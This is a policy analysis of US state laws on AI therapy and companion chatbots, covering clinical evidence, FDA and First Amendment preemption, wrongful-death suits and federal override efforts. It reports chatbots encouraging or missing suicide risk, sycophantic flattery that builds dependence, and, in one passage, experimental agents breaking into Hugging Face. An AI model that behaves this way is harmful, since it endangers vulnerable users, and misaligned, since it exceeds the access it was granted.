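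Rhode Island lets clinicians use AI for therapeutic conversations with existing patients who consent. The bill text, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2026), penalizes breaches of confidentiality but sets no penalty for offering AI therapy, though a state health agency may investigate. Under that text, the law would have taken effect on passage in June 2026, but Becker's gives a January date.

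Tennessee's law, which is less than a page long, prohibits anyone who develops or deploys an AI system from representing it to the public as a qualified mental health professional, and includes a private right of action (LexBlog, 2026). Delaware fits none of the three models well. Tobey and colleagues count it among the states with mental-health chatbot laws but don't name a bill. HB 191, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 24 of the Delaware Code*, bars a "nonhuman entity" from holding a licence as a nurse. Morrison Foerster's summary also lists physicians and physician assistants, but not therapists.

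### Evidence for choosing among the models

A regulator choosing among these policies would need to know what people would do without a mental-health chatbot. A ban might help those who would see a therapist instead, but it could leave people worse off if they would get no care or confide in a general assistant. The regulator would also need comparisons between chatbots and human therapists, and a count of serious harms in ordinary use.

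One example of the problem comes from Illinois, where Slingshot AI stopped offering its therapy app, Ash, after the ban. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that people in Illinois who downloaded Ash saw a message in which the company complained that the law had banned apps like Ash while leaving general chatbots free to cause harm. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but its former users could still open ChatGPT. Researchers could compare crisis-line calls and emergency visits in Illinois with those in similar states, although the effect of one app would be hard to detect.

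The libertarian Reason Foundation's *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* argues that Nevada's law could deny residents safe and effective treatment. The best evidence that a chatbot can provide such treatment comes from a trial of Therabot, a generative AI chatbot developed at Dartmouth College. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz and colleagues (2025) recruited 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 access to Therabot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list.

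After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by an average of 6.1 points among Therabot users and 2.6 points among people on the waiting list. Anxiety scores had fallen by 2.3 points among users and 0.1 points among those waiting. Concerns linked to eating disorders also eased more among Therabot users, and all three differences remained at eight weeks. Participants used the chatbot for more than six hours on average.

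These effects are large, but it is easy to outperform a waiting list, partly because people who know they are receiving treatment may improve because they expect to. The trial did not compare Therabot with human therapists, so it could not show that Therabot meets the requirement in Utah's defence that its risk be no greater than that of human therapy. A sample of 106 users is also far too small to measure rare harms such as suicide.

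Staff monitored Therabot's conversations and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate responses, such as medical advice. The results support using a chatbot that trained staff monitor, which none of the three 2025 statutes provides for. Utah's rules do not require human monitoring, while Illinois and Nevada bar clinicians from letting a chatbot treat clients even under supervision.

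The Illinois ban has no research exemption, so it might discourage the trials that could justify lifting it. Vermont and Rhode Island clearly improve on the Illinois text by exempting studies that an ethics board has approved.

Tests of crisis responses are less encouraging than the Therabot trial. *Performance of mental health chatbot agents in detecting and managing suicidal ideation* (Pichowicz et al., 2025) tested 29 chatbots with a series of messages suggesting a growing risk of suicide. None met the full criteria for an adequate response; fifteen gave marginal responses and fourteen gave inadequate ones.

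In *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment* (McBain et al., 2025), 13 clinical experts rated how risky it would be to answer each of 30 questions related to suicide. The researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each question 100 times. None directly answered the questions in the highest risk category, but they did not reliably distinguish the intermediate risk levels. At those levels, refusing to answer may keep useful information from some users, while answering may endanger others.

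A chatbot can also miss a risk that the user doesn't state outright. In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (2025), Moore and colleagues told chatbots that a user had just lost a job and wanted to know which New York bridges were taller than 25 metres, and some of the chatbots listed bridges.

Companies have since replaced the models in these studies. In October 2025, OpenAI reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91 percent of difficult test conversations about self-harm, up from 77 percent for the previous version. OpenAI chose the conversations and the standard for judging the responses. A regulator would need independent tests, repeated with each new model and run over long conversations as well as single messages.

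Present evidence gives only weak support for either a total ban on supervised AI therapy or letting companies sell unsupervised AI therapy with little more than a disclosure. Utah's safety policy covers the most relevant information, but companies can choose whether to file it, and the law does not require them to publish their test results.

### Professional licensing and medical devices

States license therapists, while the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software. A chatbot that treats depression looks like an unlicensed therapist to a state regulator and an unapproved device to the FDA. Congress has left most professional licensing to the states, but it has expressly preempted some state rules on devices.

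Whether the FDA regulates a chatbot depends mainly on what its maker intends it to do. Software meant to diagnose or treat a disease is generally a medical device. Since 2016, federal law has excluded from that category software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to treating disease. The FDA has chosen not to enforce its device rules against some low-risk apps, such as those that help people with a diagnosed condition practise coping skills.

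In November 2025, the FDA, which had not yet authorised any generative AI devices for mental health, asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee how to evaluate them. The FDA's position gave companies a strong reason to describe their chatbots as wellness products, and the self-help exceptions in Illinois and Nevada encourage similar wording. Seeking authorisation is also expensive. Woebot Health closed its therapy app in June 2025, and its founder, Alison Darcy, partly blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements.

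The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 bar states from imposing requirements on a device's safety or effectiveness that are "different from, or in addition to" federal ones. Under Supreme Court precedent, whether this bar applies depends heavily on how the FDA reviewed the device. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), Lora Lohr sued over a failed pacemaker that the FDA had cleared as substantially equivalent to a device already on the market, without fully examining its safety. The Court let the suit proceed because the FDA had not required any particular design.

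Charles Riegel lost a similar suit over a balloon catheter that burst during a heart procedure. The FDA had given the catheter premarket approval, its most demanding form of review, and the manufacturer could not change the design without permission. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court held 8–1 that a jury could not impose safety duties beyond those the FDA had approved. Patients may still sue under state rules that match federal requirements.

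The device clause gives little help to the maker of a chatbot that the FDA has never reviewed, because there is no federal requirement specific to that chatbot for a state law to add to. A chatbot cleared as Lohr's pacemaker was would probably remain subject to most state law. If a chatbot received premarket approval, its maker could argue under *Riegel* that Nevada's product ban is an additional safety requirement and is therefore preempted. But the first generative AI therapist might well reach the market through the FDA's "De Novo" process for new kinds of lower-risk devices, and the Court did not decide in either case how much state law that process displaces.

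Illinois would have another defence, because it requires a licensed person to conduct therapy. Under FDA regulations, the device clause does not displace state licensing of health professions. The maker of an approved chatbot would reply that the licensing rule bans its product.

Courts have disagreed about a similar conflict, over whether states can restrict drugs that the FDA has approved. In *Zogenix v. Patrick* (2014), a federal judge blocked Massachusetts from banning an approved opioid. In *GenBioPro v. Raynes* (2025), a federal appeals court let West Virginia's abortion ban stand even though it restricted use of the approved drug mifepristone.

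Vermont and Rhode Island have avoided most of this conflict. Vermont allows FDA-authorised software if a mental health professional prescribes or recommends it, and Rhode Island exempts AI tools that the FDA has reviewed and cleared. Illinois and Nevada could add similar exemptions without opening their markets to untested chatbots.

### Talk therapy as speech

Companies may find the First Amendment a more useful argument than device preemption because it does not depend on FDA approval. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), licensed counsellor Kaley Chiles challenged Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors. The law barred counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, but allowed them to support a minor's exploration of identity or gender transition. Chiles only talks with her clients, some of whom want the help that Colorado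 prohibited.

The lower courts had treated therapy as professional conduct and applied a lenient test. On March 31, 2026, the Supreme Court held 8–1 that Colorado was regulating Chiles's speech and discriminating by viewpoint. Justice Gorsuch wrote that speech does not become conduct just because a state calls it treatment. The Court sent the case back for much stricter review of the law as applied to her talk therapy. Chiles had not challenged the ban on physical techniques, such as electric shocks.

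Bloomberg Law's *Chiles Alters Trajectory for Professional Speech Cases* (2026) predicts that the decision will affect other laws on medical practice. Illinois can no longer defend its ban simply by classifying therapy as conduct. The ban also depends on a conversation's purpose, which gives a company grounds to argue that it regulates speech based on content.

But Illinois prohibits AI therapists regardless of what they tell users about sexuality or any other subject, so its law does not favour one side of a debate. Justice Kagan, joined by Justice Sotomayor, wrote that a viewpoint-neutral law would raise "a different and more difficult question", and suggested that such laws might not need the strictest review when applied in counsellors' offices. Justice Jackson, the lone dissenter, would give states even more freedom to regulate.

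The majority's discussion of licensing could help either side. Gorsuch described licensing laws as traditionally setting the qualifications for a profession, and Illinois requires a qualification. But he also noted that the first state law licensing counsellors appears to date only from 1976, which makes it harder to defend the ban as part of a long tradition. *Chiles* concerned a human speaker, and courts have not yet decided how far a company can claim the same protection for words its software generates, or how far users can claim a right to receive them.

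Nevada's and Tennessee's limits on claims are easier to defend when a claim is false, since the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising. Nevada's rule could fail if the claim is true. If a large trial showed that a chatbot was as effective as a therapist, its maker could argue that the state may not stop the company from telling customers that the chatbot provides professional care.

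Utah's required notices look safest, because *Chiles* left the *Zauderer* rule on factual disclosures in place. The state's limits on using people's chatbot messages for advertising carry more risk. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the use of pharmacy records for marketing. Utah can argue that it protects what patients themselves confide, whereas Vermont was mainly trying to stop drug companies from using doctors' prescribing histories to promote their products.

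The majority in *Chiles* was more comfortable with malpractice suits than with Colorado's ban, because a patient who sues must prove that a breach of duty caused an injury. Gorsuch wrote that this requirement may leave enough room for protected speech. A family that can prove a chatbot's words injured their child may therefore have a stronger answer to a First Amendment defence than a state that bans AI therapy before anyone is hurt.

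## Lawsuits and attorney-general investigations under general state law

Families and states can sue chatbot companies even without a chatbot-specific statute. Most of their cases so far rest on older state law, much of it made by judges. Negligence law lets people recover damages when a company breaches its duty of care, the obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. Product liability law makes manufacturers pay for injuries their defective products cause, sometimes even if they were careful. Attorneys general can also enforce consumer-protection statutes, which forbid unfair or deceptive business practices.

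Congress can preempt general state law, so a preemption clause aimed at chatbot statutes might also end suits brought under general state law. Law professor Goldman wrote in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the moratorium Congress was then considering "may or may not" reduce the threat of such suits, depending on its final wording.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In April 2023, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III started using Character.AI, an app that lets users talk with chatbots that play fictional or famous people. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he felt he had fallen in love with a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. He quit his school basketball team and saw a therapist, who did not know about the app and blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. He found it five days later and asked the character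 what she would think if he came home to her right away. The chatbot replied "please do", and he took his own life.

Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, which applied Florida law. Her claims included negligence, product liability, failure to warn, deceptive trade practices and wrongful death. The companies asked the judge to dismiss the case. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's facts are true and asks only whether the law would allow the claims. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let nearly all of them proceed (*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, 2025).

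The companies argued that Character.AI was a service, to which strict product liability does not apply. Conway held that it was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Under this test, missing age checks and the lack of any way to block indecent content count as defects, while a character's remarks about suicide count as expression. Human mannerisms are harder to classify because a chatbot can produce them only in words. Garcia objected that the characters stuttered and typed "Uhm" to seem human, and Conway listed this among the design choices.

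Florida law usually makes people liable for another person's suicide only if they had custody of that person, and Garcia conceded that the companies never had physical custody of Sewell. Conway still found that the companies owed a duty of care, because they had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and could control that risk. She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because the conduct was directed at Sewell and not at his mother.

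On the First Amendment, Conway agreed that Character Technologies could assert its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The company had compared its characters to those in video games without explaining why words assembled by a language model express anything. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech organisation FIRE, calls her analysis cursory and notes that defendants have no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately. Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the decision and no jury heard the evidence. Other judges may follow Conway's reasoning but are not bound by it.

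The ruling also kept Google in the case. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to the chatbot and supplied the computing power it ran on, and Conway held that this could make Google liable as a component manufacturer. Companion chatbot statutes mostly bind the operator, so general tort law can apply to companies that those statutes don't cover.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on August 26, 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their 16-year-old son's suicide and helped him plan it. The complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), makes seven claims under California law. Four allege defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, and negligence. The others are for unfair competition, wrongful death, and the harm Adam could have sued over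 had he lived.

The Raines base their design claim partly on the allegation, reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), that OpenAI already had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If they can prove this, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that a safer design was impractical.

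In January 2026, a judge grouped Raine with other California suits so one court could manage their shared evidence and legal questions. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 cases. By July there were about two dozen, and lawyers told the court to expect 50 or more, as Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. More than a year after the Raines sued, the families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026).

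### State investigations and suits

Kentucky brought the first state case against an AI chatbot company early in 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). The suit accused Character Technologies of violating Kentucky's consumer-protection and privacy laws by exposing minors to harm through human-like design and weak safeguards. On June 1, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it also sued Sam Altman personally. According to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, the state's requests include a finding that marketing and selling ChatGPT in Florida is a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights shared by the whole community.

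On June 12, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of a coalition of 42 state attorneys general (Bernama, *OpenAI Being Investigated By Coalition Of 42 US State Attorneys General*, 2026). The coalition wanted documents on advertising, health data, minors and older users, and how OpenAI keeps people engaged. It also asked about sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them. A subpoena is a demand for evidence and does not mean that OpenAI broke the law. The company said it was cooperating.

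Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They mainly allege that OpenAI told parents and other users that its products were safe when they were harmful (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They also accuse OpenAI of using flattery and simulated emotion to build dependence, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. Many of the claims resemble those that states settled with Meta in August over teenagers' use of social media. The eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are not fully independent of one another.

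None of these eight states had a companion chatbot law in force when it sued. Neither did Oregon, which sued OpenAI over child safety in November (Campbell, 2026, *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety*).

Attorneys general have also applied general law to problems unrelated to companionship. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. California's attorney general sued in November under the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws. The complaint, *People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards. Alabama is investigating the same incident under its Deceptive Trade Practices Act.

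### What lawsuits add to statutes

Litigation can force companies to hand over internal documents, as it did in the tobacco cases. The annual reports that California and Washington require will show how many crisis referrals an operator made, but not what its staff knew about the risks. Garcia's complaint alleged that Google employees had researched the dangers of an earlier chatbot model and that Google had refused to release it publicly over safety concerns. Kentucky has already obtained some of Character Technologies' records, including a count of more than 21.6 million US accounts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The public does not always see such evidence, because companies can settle before trial and courts can seal documents.

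Lawsuits can also compensate families for a death or serious injury, whereas many statutory penalties go to the state. But plaintiffs can collect only what the defendant can pay. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 with more than $50 million in debt, as Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reported. Bankruptcy normally pauses private suits, and injured people without a secured claim may recover only part of what the company owes them. The company blamed development costs as well as potential liability, so the filing does not show that lawsuits alone bankrupted it.

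Companies often respond to lawsuits before any court rules. OpenAI published a list of planned safeguards on the day the Raines sued, including easier access to emergency services. Character Technologies restricted minors' access to some features while several states were investigating it. Such changes may not last, however, whereas a statute would also bind anyone who bought the company. In Character Technologies' bankruptcy, 40 attorneys general warned that a buyer could reverse the company's restrictions on minors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

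In an emergency, courts can act faster than legislatures. In April 2026, a woman alleged in a California lawsuit that her ex-boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and that the chatbot had fed his delusions about her. Within about a week, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account suspended until a hearing in May (Bloomberg Law, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026).

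### Objections to regulating by lawsuit

Suits for damages usually take years. Thousands of plaintiffs have sued social media companies over harm to children's mental health, but lawyers in Los Angeles were still arguing over the second and third test trials in the summer of 2026, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos. Fight Bid To Merge 2 Bellwether Trials In LA*. The chatbot cases started later and may move just as slowly. By the time a jury decides whether the version of ChatGPT that Adam Raine used was defective, OpenAI will have replaced it several times.

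Different courts may also rule differently on similar facts. The October suits and Florida's put many of the same claims before nine state courts. Even one family's claims can be split between state and federal court. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself after long use of ChatGPT. Whether the chatbot contributed to her death is at issue in a state case, and whether it contributed to his is at issue in a federal one. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause the federal case for the state case, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Grouping cases before one judge reduces such conflicts within California but not between states.

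Causation may be the families' hardest problem. A plaintiff must show that the defect probably contributed to the particular death, and suicide rarely has one cause. Sewell's therapist had diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. A jury would have had to decide whether the app caused his decline, worsened it, or attracted a boy who was already unwell. Chat logs record in unusual detail what the product did in the final hours, but they cannot show what would have happened without it. Statutes avoid much of this difficulty because a state can require a crisis protocol without proving that the lack of one caused a death.

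The companies' broadest complaint is that one jury could set policy for the whole country. If OpenAI lost a large verdict in San Francisco, it might redesign ChatGPT everywhere, even though voters in other states had no say. The Supreme Court similarly worried in *Riegel*, the case about the burst heart catheter, that a jury sees the person a design injured but not the patients it helped. A jury in a chatbot case would hear from a bereaved family but not from the lonely users who found comfort in the same features.

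This objection has some force, but it exaggerates the effect of a single verdict. One jury's decision does not bind the next, and judges can reduce or overturn awards. California law also allows jurors in design-defect cases to weigh a product's benefits against its dangers, and OpenAI can present evidence of those benefits. Companies usually come under pressure to change a product nationwide after a run of similar verdicts, which gives them more information about their risks than one verdict could.

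### When is a law "generally applicable"?

The exception for generally applicable laws in many federal AI bills might not protect every ordinary lawsuit, as the Raines' design claim shows.

If Congress preempted state laws that regulate AI systems but exempted generally applicable ones, the Raines and OpenAI could dispute which kind of law their case involves. The Raines argue that ChatGPT was defective because it kept talking with Adam when it should have ended the conversation. They could point out that California's rule on defective products also covers ladders and cars, and that no legislator wrote it with AI in mind. OpenAI could reply that the rule requires nothing specific until a jury applies it, and that a verdict would create a duty to make chatbots end conversations about suicide, which would clearly be an AI regulation if a legislature enacted it.

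A court that looks at where the rule comes from would let the suit proceed, but one that looks at what the rule requires of OpenAI might dismiss it. *Riegel* gives OpenAI some support. The Riegels argued that New York's tort rules applied to all products and so were not requirements "with respect to" medical devices, but the Supreme Court held that the device clause could displace general duties too. An FDA regulation preserved state requirements "of general applicability", such as electrical codes, but the Court found that it did not clearly protect the Riegels' suit. The Raines would have a better argument if Congress put the exception in the statute itself, though they would still need to persuade a court that it covers the duty a verdict would impose.

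Some claims mix general and AI-specific law. In many states, a plaintiff can prove negligence by showing that the defendant broke a safety statute. California's unfair-competition law lets people sue over business practices that other laws forbid. If a family used either kind of claim to enforce the crisis protocol in SB 243, the right to sue would come from general law and the standard from a chatbot statute. If Congress had preempted SB 243, a court would probably find the claim preempted too, because otherwise the family could still enforce the preempted statute through general law.

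Preemption could also depend on the remedy. An injunction that dictates how a company must change its product looks more like regulation than a damages award, which leaves that decision to the company. The Florida suit asks the court to declare that OpenAI breached its duty of care and to limit how the company collects minors' data. A judge could find the second request preempted but not the first, even though both rest on laws that cover every business in the state.

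The attorneys general's cases also test the exception, because questions about false advertising fit easily within ordinary consumer protection, but questions about sycophancy concern how a company trains and tests its model. Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026) warns that Congress could promise to preserve consumer protection and then define any investigation of model behaviour as a prohibited AI rule. Congress could also make the exception too broad. California's Hugging Face suit uses general law to challenge how a leading laboratory tests its most advanced models, an area that supporters of a national standard most want to leave to federal regulators.

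Congress could avoid much of this uncertainty by naming the claims it wants to preserve. A savings clause could preserve suits for damages over death or injury, including design-defect claims, even when a verdict would require changes to an AI system. Congress could separately specify whether attorneys general may seek injunctions that change how a model works. Members who disagree about those suits may prefer the vaguer phrase, because each side can expect the courts to adopt its reading.

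## Attempts to override state AI laws in general, 2025–2026

By December 2026, Congress had not passed a general AI preemption statute, so companies could not use one against a state chatbot law or a family's lawsuit. Since 2025, members of Congress and the White House had tried several times to write one or to get a similar result by other means. Most of these proposals covered AI as a whole, so their effect on a chatbot law depended on wording that drafters chose with other laws in mind.

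### The 2025 moratorium

The broadest attempt was the ten-year moratorium in the 2025 budget bill. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it would have barred states from enforcing laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. States could have kept laws that make AI easier to deploy. The ban would have covered New York's companion chatbot law, which regulates an AI system by requiring it to interrupt conversations every three hours. In the Senate, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, turned the ban into a condition on federal broadband money, so a state could have kept its chatbot law by giving up the money.

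In late June 2025, Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt several kinds of state law, including laws on children's online safety. But even an exempt law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Operators could have argued that break reminders or age checks imposed such a burden, and a court would have had to decide. Rules that mainly protect adults, such as Illinois's ban on AI therapy, had no clear exemption.

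Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later, saying the text could still let technology companies exploit children. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. Not all 99 senators opposed it, since Cruz himself voted for removal once the deal had collapsed. A revived moratorium would probably fall outside the budget process and need 60 Senate votes, according to the Center for American Progress.

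### The executive order of December 2025

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Because an order cannot displace state law by itself, Trump told officials to look for powers they might already have. Andy Jung's commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF) lists what they had done by June 22, 2026.

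| Tool | Result by June 22, 2026 | Possible effect on a chatbot law |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force to sue states | Began January 9; joined a suit against Colorado | Could challenge any state AI law it considers unlawful |
| Commerce Department list of "onerous" laws | Three months late | Could include duties to report crisis referrals, as compelled speech |
| Loss of some broadband money for states on the list | No policy notice | None without the list |
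| Federal Communications Commission proceeding on a disclosure standard | Waiting for the list | Could challenge state notice and reporting rules, if the agency has the power |
| Federal Trade Commission statement on truthful outputs | Three months late | Probably little |

The last tool relies on the theory that some state laws force AI models to give false answers, and that federal law against deceptive business practices preempts those laws. This theory fits chatbot laws poorly, since a state that requires a chatbot to disclose that it is software is requiring a true statement.

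The broadband condition covers "non-deployment funds", the money left over after a state has paid to build networks. Trump also told agencies to consider making other grants conditional on a state's promise not to enforce its AI laws while it receives the money. Such a condition could put more pressure on a state than a lawsuit would, because the state might agree not to enforce a law that no court has found invalid.

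None of these steps had targeted a chatbot law by June 22. The task force's first case concerned the Colorado AI Act, a law against discrimination by AI systems. The act was the only state AI law Trump's order singled out (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado on April 9, and the Justice Department joined two weeks later. Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and the court blocked enforcement three days later. Legislators then replaced the act with a narrower one.

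Jung counts the case as the task force's first win. But the state had agreed to stop before the judge acted, so the case is weak evidence of how a contested suit would end. The department's argument would also be hard to reuse. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* explains that the government relied on the Equal Protection Clause, claiming that the act "compels discrimination". A crisis protocol that treats every suicidal user alike raises no such issue. Operators could reuse more of xAI's complaint, which also attacked the act as vague and as a burden on interstate commerce. Colorado's ban on chatbot responses that simulate emotional dependence, for example, might be open to a vagueness claim.

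The White House may have had more influence on bills that had not yet passed. MultiState's article on the administration's pressure on states describes a Tennessee bill by Republican Senator Ken Yager that covered both advanced AI models and companion chatbots. Two weeks after telling a committee that the bill protected children, Yager supported an amendment removing the rules on advanced models. The amendment did not target the chatbot rules, but Tennessee is still not among the twelve states with a companion chatbot law. Elsewhere, the order had little visible effect on chatbot bills. Ten of the twelve states passed their laws after Trump signed it.

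### The exception for children

Trump told his advisers to prepare a preemption bill but not to propose overriding "otherwise lawful" state laws on child safety. This exception limits only what the advisers may recommend to Congress. The Commerce Department could still put Washington's chatbot law on its list, and the Justice Department could still sue over it.

The exception also doesn't cover rules that protect adults. Congress could follow it exactly and still preempt Washington State's reminder requirement for adult users. Illinois's ban on AI therapy would be difficult to defend as a child safety law because it protects users of every age.

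In March 2026 the White House published its recommendations, the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence. It called on Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" (quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*). The phrase is close to the wording that caused the 2025 compromise to fail. The framework would let states enforce generally applicable laws that protect children. These would include a ban on child sexual abuse material, even material made with AI, but might not include California's SB 243, which applies only to chatbots. The order's exception for child safety did not require laws to be generally applicable, so the framework arguably offers chatbot laws less protection than the order promised.

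Blackburn had released her own draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, two days earlier. The law firm Proskauer finds that the draft shares the framework's emphasis on protecting minors but differs on liability and preemption. It would displace state laws that conflict with its provisions. Most chatbot laws would remain in force, since an operator can usually obey both a federal rule and a stricter state one. The bill would also help families suing over a death. According to the National Law Review, it would impose a federal duty of care and preserve generally applicable law, including judge-made law.

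Jung thinks a bill from Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell could also lead to preemption. The bill would have a federal centre help agencies develop voluntary best practices for AI, and he argues that agencies could then occupy the whole field and displace state laws by implication. This seems unlikely, because courts have even less reason to infer field preemption from voluntary standards than from detailed mandatory rules.

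### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would require developers of the most advanced models to report serious safety incidents, and the largest developers would also have to publish safety plans and hire federally licensed auditors. In return, for three years states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model".

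The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office describes the preempted laws as those "specifically targeting" development. "Targeting" suggests a court should look at a law's aim, while "regulating" could also cover its effects. The draft's own findings also use "targeting", which would help a state argue for the narrower reading.

The definitions of "model" and "development" limit the clause. "Model" covers the numerical weights that a system learns from data, but not a chatbot product built on those weights. "Development" covers what a developer does to the model before deployment, such as choosing training goals, adjusting the weights, and deciding whether the model is safe enough to release. The draft preserves state laws on the offering and use of AI products after deployment. It also preserves generally applicable laws and common-law remedies, which the Office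 of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says include product liability claims.

Applied to companion chatbots, the text would probably work as follows.

| State rule or claim | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly notice that the chatbot is not human | Survives | The operator adds it to the product |
| Crisis protocol | Survives | Separate software can detect a warning sign and show a hotline number |
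| Reasonable measures against romantic role-play with minors | Probably survives | Instructions and filters can limit it without retraining |
| Connecticut's limits on offering risky chatbots to minors | Probably survives | The operator can stop offering them to minors |
| Duty to train a model not to flatter users | Preempted | It dictates a training goal |
| Duty to test a model for emotional manipulation before release | Preempted | It controls the decision to deploy |
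| Suit for damages over a model's training | Survives | The draft preserves common-law remedies |

The dispute is over whether the draft Great American AI Act would preempt state rules on what a chatbot may say. *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that a ban on chatbots capable of encouraging self-harm regulates development "by definition", because a company can comply only by training the model differently. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a guide from the law firm DLA Piper, instead lists companion chatbot laws among those the draft would leave alone.

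Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, takes a position between them. He expects courts to ask what a law does in practice, as the Supreme Court did in *National Meat Association v. Harris* when it treated California's ban on selling certain meat as a command to slaughterhouses. By the same logic, a state could not avoid preemption by banning the sale of any chatbot whose model had learned from romantic conversations. Bullock says child safety laws such as Idaho's "might (or might not)" be preempted if operators could realistically comply only through training.

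*A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, a post in the newsletter Out of Control, replies that Bullock treats AI development and AI *model* development as the same thing. Many operators rent a model from another company and cannot change its weights, but they can still comply with Idaho's law through filters, crisis-routing software, parental controls and human review. Idaho's legislature also provided that a model's developer is not liable when another company's chatbot service breaks the law.

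The reply is more persuasive for Idaho's law. If a company that never changes the model's weights can comply, a court would struggle to find that the law specifically regulates training. Bullock's concern is stronger for a law that requires a result filters cannot reliably achieve, such as a flat ban on any chatbot capable of encouraging self-harm. A legislature could reduce the risk by requiring reasonable measures and letting operators choose them, as Washington does.

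The line between development and deployment is harder to draw when one company both trains the model and runs the chatbot. Suppose a state ordered OpenAI to correct a deployed model that had become sycophantic. OpenAI could argue that correcting it means training a new version, which is development, and the state would answer that it was regulating a product already in use. The draft protects laws on activities "upon or after" deployment but does not make clear which description applies. According to WLF, Anthropic has urged that courts resolve such ambiguity in favour of state authority. Writing that rule into the statute would preserve most chatbot laws.

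The exception for common-law remedies would let families sue over a defect in a model's training, but states could not pass laws to prevent that defect before another death. A jury could find that ChatGPT's training made it defective and award damages to the Raines, for example, even though California's legislature could not require OpenAI to train it differently.

If a court found a state rule on chatbot training preempted, the draft would not replace it, because the draft's federal duties concern catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over an AI system. Bullock calls the draft the best federal plan yet for those risks, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written, partly because it would also stop states through 2029 from passing new laws on model development. He also thinks it is politically unwise to preempt popular child safety laws with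 a bill that has no child safety provisions.

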